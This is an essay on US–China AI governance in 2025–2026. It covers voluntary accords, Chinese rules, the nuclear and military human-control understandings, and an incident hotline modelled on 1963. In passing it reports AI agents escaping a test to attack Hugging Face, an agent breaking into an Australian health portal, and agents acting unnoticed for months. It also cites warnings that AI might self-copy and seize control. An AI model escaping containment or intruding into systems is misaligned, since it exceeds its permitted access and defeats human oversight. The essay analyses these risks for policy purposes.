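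Three days later Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it morally binding.

The accord is compatible with the refusal to slow AI development, because an auditor can check how carefully a company works without limiting how fast it works. It had some effect, as OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators show, but it places no obligations on the government. Early in 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had signed a strategy to turn the American military into an "AI-first" force, according to a Chinese state television report in 水母网's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

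### Chinese warnings and Chinese rules

Chinese leaders talk about loss of control more readily than Trump does. Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reports that Xi said at the White House in September that the two largest powers had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In November, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called the technology the common wealth of all humanity and objected to exclusive blocs, according to 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked American visitors for more cooperation on AI and opposed excessive "securitization", the same word the scholars use.

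The clearest official text is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2024. It warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from people. A second version, issued a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles, but both versions only make recommendations.

China's binding AI rules mostly address harms other than catastrophe. The *Interim Measures* on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services that can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment. They forbid content that undermines the state or the socialist system, along with discrimination, false information and other harms. They exempt organizations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover a laboratory that tests a powerful model without releasing it.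 The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from such a test. The amended *Cybersecurity Law*, in force since January 2026, directs the state to strengthen the monitoring of AI risks and the supervision of AI safety, but it doesn't limit what anyone may build.

Chinese regulators can keep a model off the market and have used that power mainly to protect political order. American testers look for more of the catastrophic dangers, but under their agreements they can only advise.

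Xi's warnings also serve China's interests as the country that is behind in AI. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. The Soviet Union was also behind when it proposed banning atomic weapons in 1946. But a state that is behind can also be sincerely afraid. A rule that hurt China's own interests, such as a ban on publishing models that could help to make biological weapons, would be better evidence of sincerity, because Chinese companies have won users all over the world by giving their models away.

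### Human control of nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the American delegation of technical experts and the Chinese delegation of political and foreign policy officials. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries until 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks modest.

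The Lima statement addresses a danger that could kill hundreds of millions of people, but the governments gave up very little by making it. The United States had already said in its 2022 nuclear review that it would keep a human involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons, and few rulers would want to give a machine the power to start a war on their behalf. The statement doesn't provide for inspections, which would be difficult anyway because a promise about software inside a command bunker is about as hard to check as any promise could be. It also doesn't cover AI that only advises the person who decides.

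The United States and China did not continue the Geneva talks after the US presidency changed hands in January 2025. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years since Geneva without another official meeting on the subject.

### The hotline of 1963

When governments returned to the subject in 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy suggested something like the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The comparison is good because the superpowers set up that line while each still saw the other as its main enemy.

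During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take many hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva to create a direct link, an encrypted telegraph line that began working that August. They could agree to it because each wanted to avoid a war that neither had chosen, even if they did not accept that humanity needed protection from nuclear weapons in general.

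The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He used the hotline to tell Premier Kosygin why, so that the Soviet fleet nearby would not mistake the flights for an attack.

The hotline probably made a war by misunderstanding less likely, but it did not restrain either superpower. Their combined arsenals roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986, which increased the damage any war would have done. The hotline therefore counts against P4 if P4 means that rivals do nothing useful, but not if it means that they don't do enough.

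A hotline also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined the American defence secretary's request for a call.

### One dialogue under two names

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI. Bessent said at the time that they would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, the sort of danger that best suits a national security framing. By September, Washington also wanted to raise the alleged copying of American models and the prospect of a Chinese model with strong cyberattack capabilities, a source told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint. The same report described swarms of AI agents that had acted unnoticed for months.

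The Washington summit produced an incident channel and a regular dialogue. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. It said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called the talks the China-US AI Dialogue. It said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The American name is also misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the dialogue need not discuss superintelligence.

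The governments may also want different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China treated the earlier talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans treated them as a specialized channel for managing national security risks. The two chief trade negotiators, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, lead the new talks, which grew out of trade negotiations. Having such powerful people in charge is an improvement on 2024, but a government angry about tariffs or rare earths could easily suspend the AI talks in protest.

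Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House statement also leaves out when the channel will open and what each side must disclose. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told Chinese television that he understood the channel was already running. Yet in mid-November an AFP report in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, still described it as an idea that the leaders would try to advance.

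AFP also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on the case where such a line would help most, which is when AI agents from one country get into the other's infrastructure. It is unclear how either government could show that it had not ordered an attack. They could use the line to explain what had happened, and perhaps to request that the agents be shut down. But governments have to know about an incident before they can report it. OpenAI apologized in late September for an agent that had broken into an Australian government health data portal in June. In 1963 each leader could count on his own armed forces to tell him what they had launched, but a president who relies on companies to disclose what their agents have done needs a law that makes them report quickly.

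### What Shenzhen added

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", in Xinhua's words, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI on the same trip, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

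Bessent described the main new result the next day, telling CNBC that both presidents wanted a human involved in every major military operation. He added that this has "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This position goes further than the Lima statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

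Human involvement may also protect people less than it seems to. In September CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because an analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. People were in charge throughout, as Bessent's rule requires, but the forces avoided the mistake only because an officer had time to doubt the intelligence, checked it at the last moment and found that a machine had helped to write it.

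WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* reports that Trump also said he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", without giving details. He said there was no third country to make them with, and still described AI as a race that one side would win. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports that when a reporter asked what guardrails on a "minimum basis" meant, Trump replied that they had not gone into definitions.

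Three days before the summit, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* describes the aim as thwarting China's ability to train frontier models. The Treasury, which leads the American side of the AI dialogue, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The rule may well slow the development of dangerous AI in China, but it does so by restraining a rival.

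聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments had scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. It is uncertain whether that round took place, so the grades below do not depend on it.

| Measure | Attention to catastrophe | Right risk | Restraint on the state itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| American testing of models | Yes | Yes for biological and cyber misuse | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | Yes | Depends on what the auditors examine | None, and voluntary for companies |
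| Chinese safety framework, 2024 | Yes | Yes, including loss of control | None |
| Chinese rules on public AI services, 2023 | Little | Mostly political order | Binds companies, with an exemption for work not offered to the public |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Yes | Yes, for one narrow danger | A promise to avoid what neither side seems to have wanted |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Yes | Yes for misunderstandings, less for loss of control itself | None |
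| Military AI understanding, 2026 | Yes | Yes, though nobody has defined "major" | An unwritten promise |

### Cheap beginnings or cheap substitutes

On the hopeful reading, rival governments are starting to address the danger and have sensibly begun with the easy parts. In six months they went from no official talks on AI to an incident channel and an understanding on military use. One participant in the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that such dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. A Chinese expert quoted by aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends narrow work on shared risks, including exercises and common terms. Bessent expects the governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, which could make it easier to write a limit later.

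On a sceptical reading, rival governments have taken only steps that don't set them back in the AI race. Ilaria Mazzocco, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told WFTV that neither the United States nor China has much incentive to restrict its own capabilities if it doubts that the other will. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chan's explanation implies that the talks could end if China caught up.

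The measures so far hardly show whether governments are serious about the danger, because a government would take them in either case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that serious governments set up an incident channel 90 per cent of the time, and that governments interested only in easy gestures do so 70 per cent of the time. Someone who began 50 per cent confident that the governments are serious should move only to 56 per cent after seeing a channel set up. Now suppose that serious governments accept a limit that demands real sacrifice within a year 30 per cent of the time, and the others 3 per cent. One such limit would raise the 50 per cent to 91. A year without one would lower it only to 42, so the lack of such limits is not yet strong evidence for the sceptics either.

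On P4, I think the record supports Sears more on restraint than on attention. Officials in both governments have noticed catastrophic risks, and American officials have funded useful tests, mainly with national security in mind. Neither government has clearly given up anything it wanted to build. Strictly, P4 is about whether the danger has risen or fallen as a result, and nobody can say which.

The evidence on P5 is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union also reduced the risk of misunderstanding in 1963, by agreeing to set up a hotline, while they built more weapons. But misunderstanding was one of the most likely routes to nuclear war. People could lose control of an AI system even if Washington and Beijing communicated perfectly, so a hotline would provide less safety against AI.

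Later conduct could separate the two readings, provided it costs the government something:

| Conduct to watch for | Why a government making cheap gestures would avoid it |
|---|---|
| It uses the channel to report a serious failure at one of its own companies before the other side finds out | The report embarrasses the company and reveals what it is working on |
| It gives its testers power to block a model, and they use it on a leading domestic company | A competitor abroad may catch up |
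| China forbids the release of a model because of biological or cyber danger, or extends its rules to internal testing | Its companies lose users and speed |
| Washington offers to relax some chip controls in return for limits that it can verify | It gives up part of its lead |
| Either military delays a system it wants because people cannot supervise it properly | The other military may field one first |

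Timing would also matter, because a delay means more when the rival is three months behind than when it is eighteen. If both governments dropped a rule after their next quarrel over chips, that would show the rule had been part of the trade truce all along. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the Geneva channel lapsed at the last change of president, after producing one round of talks and one sentence about nuclear weapons.
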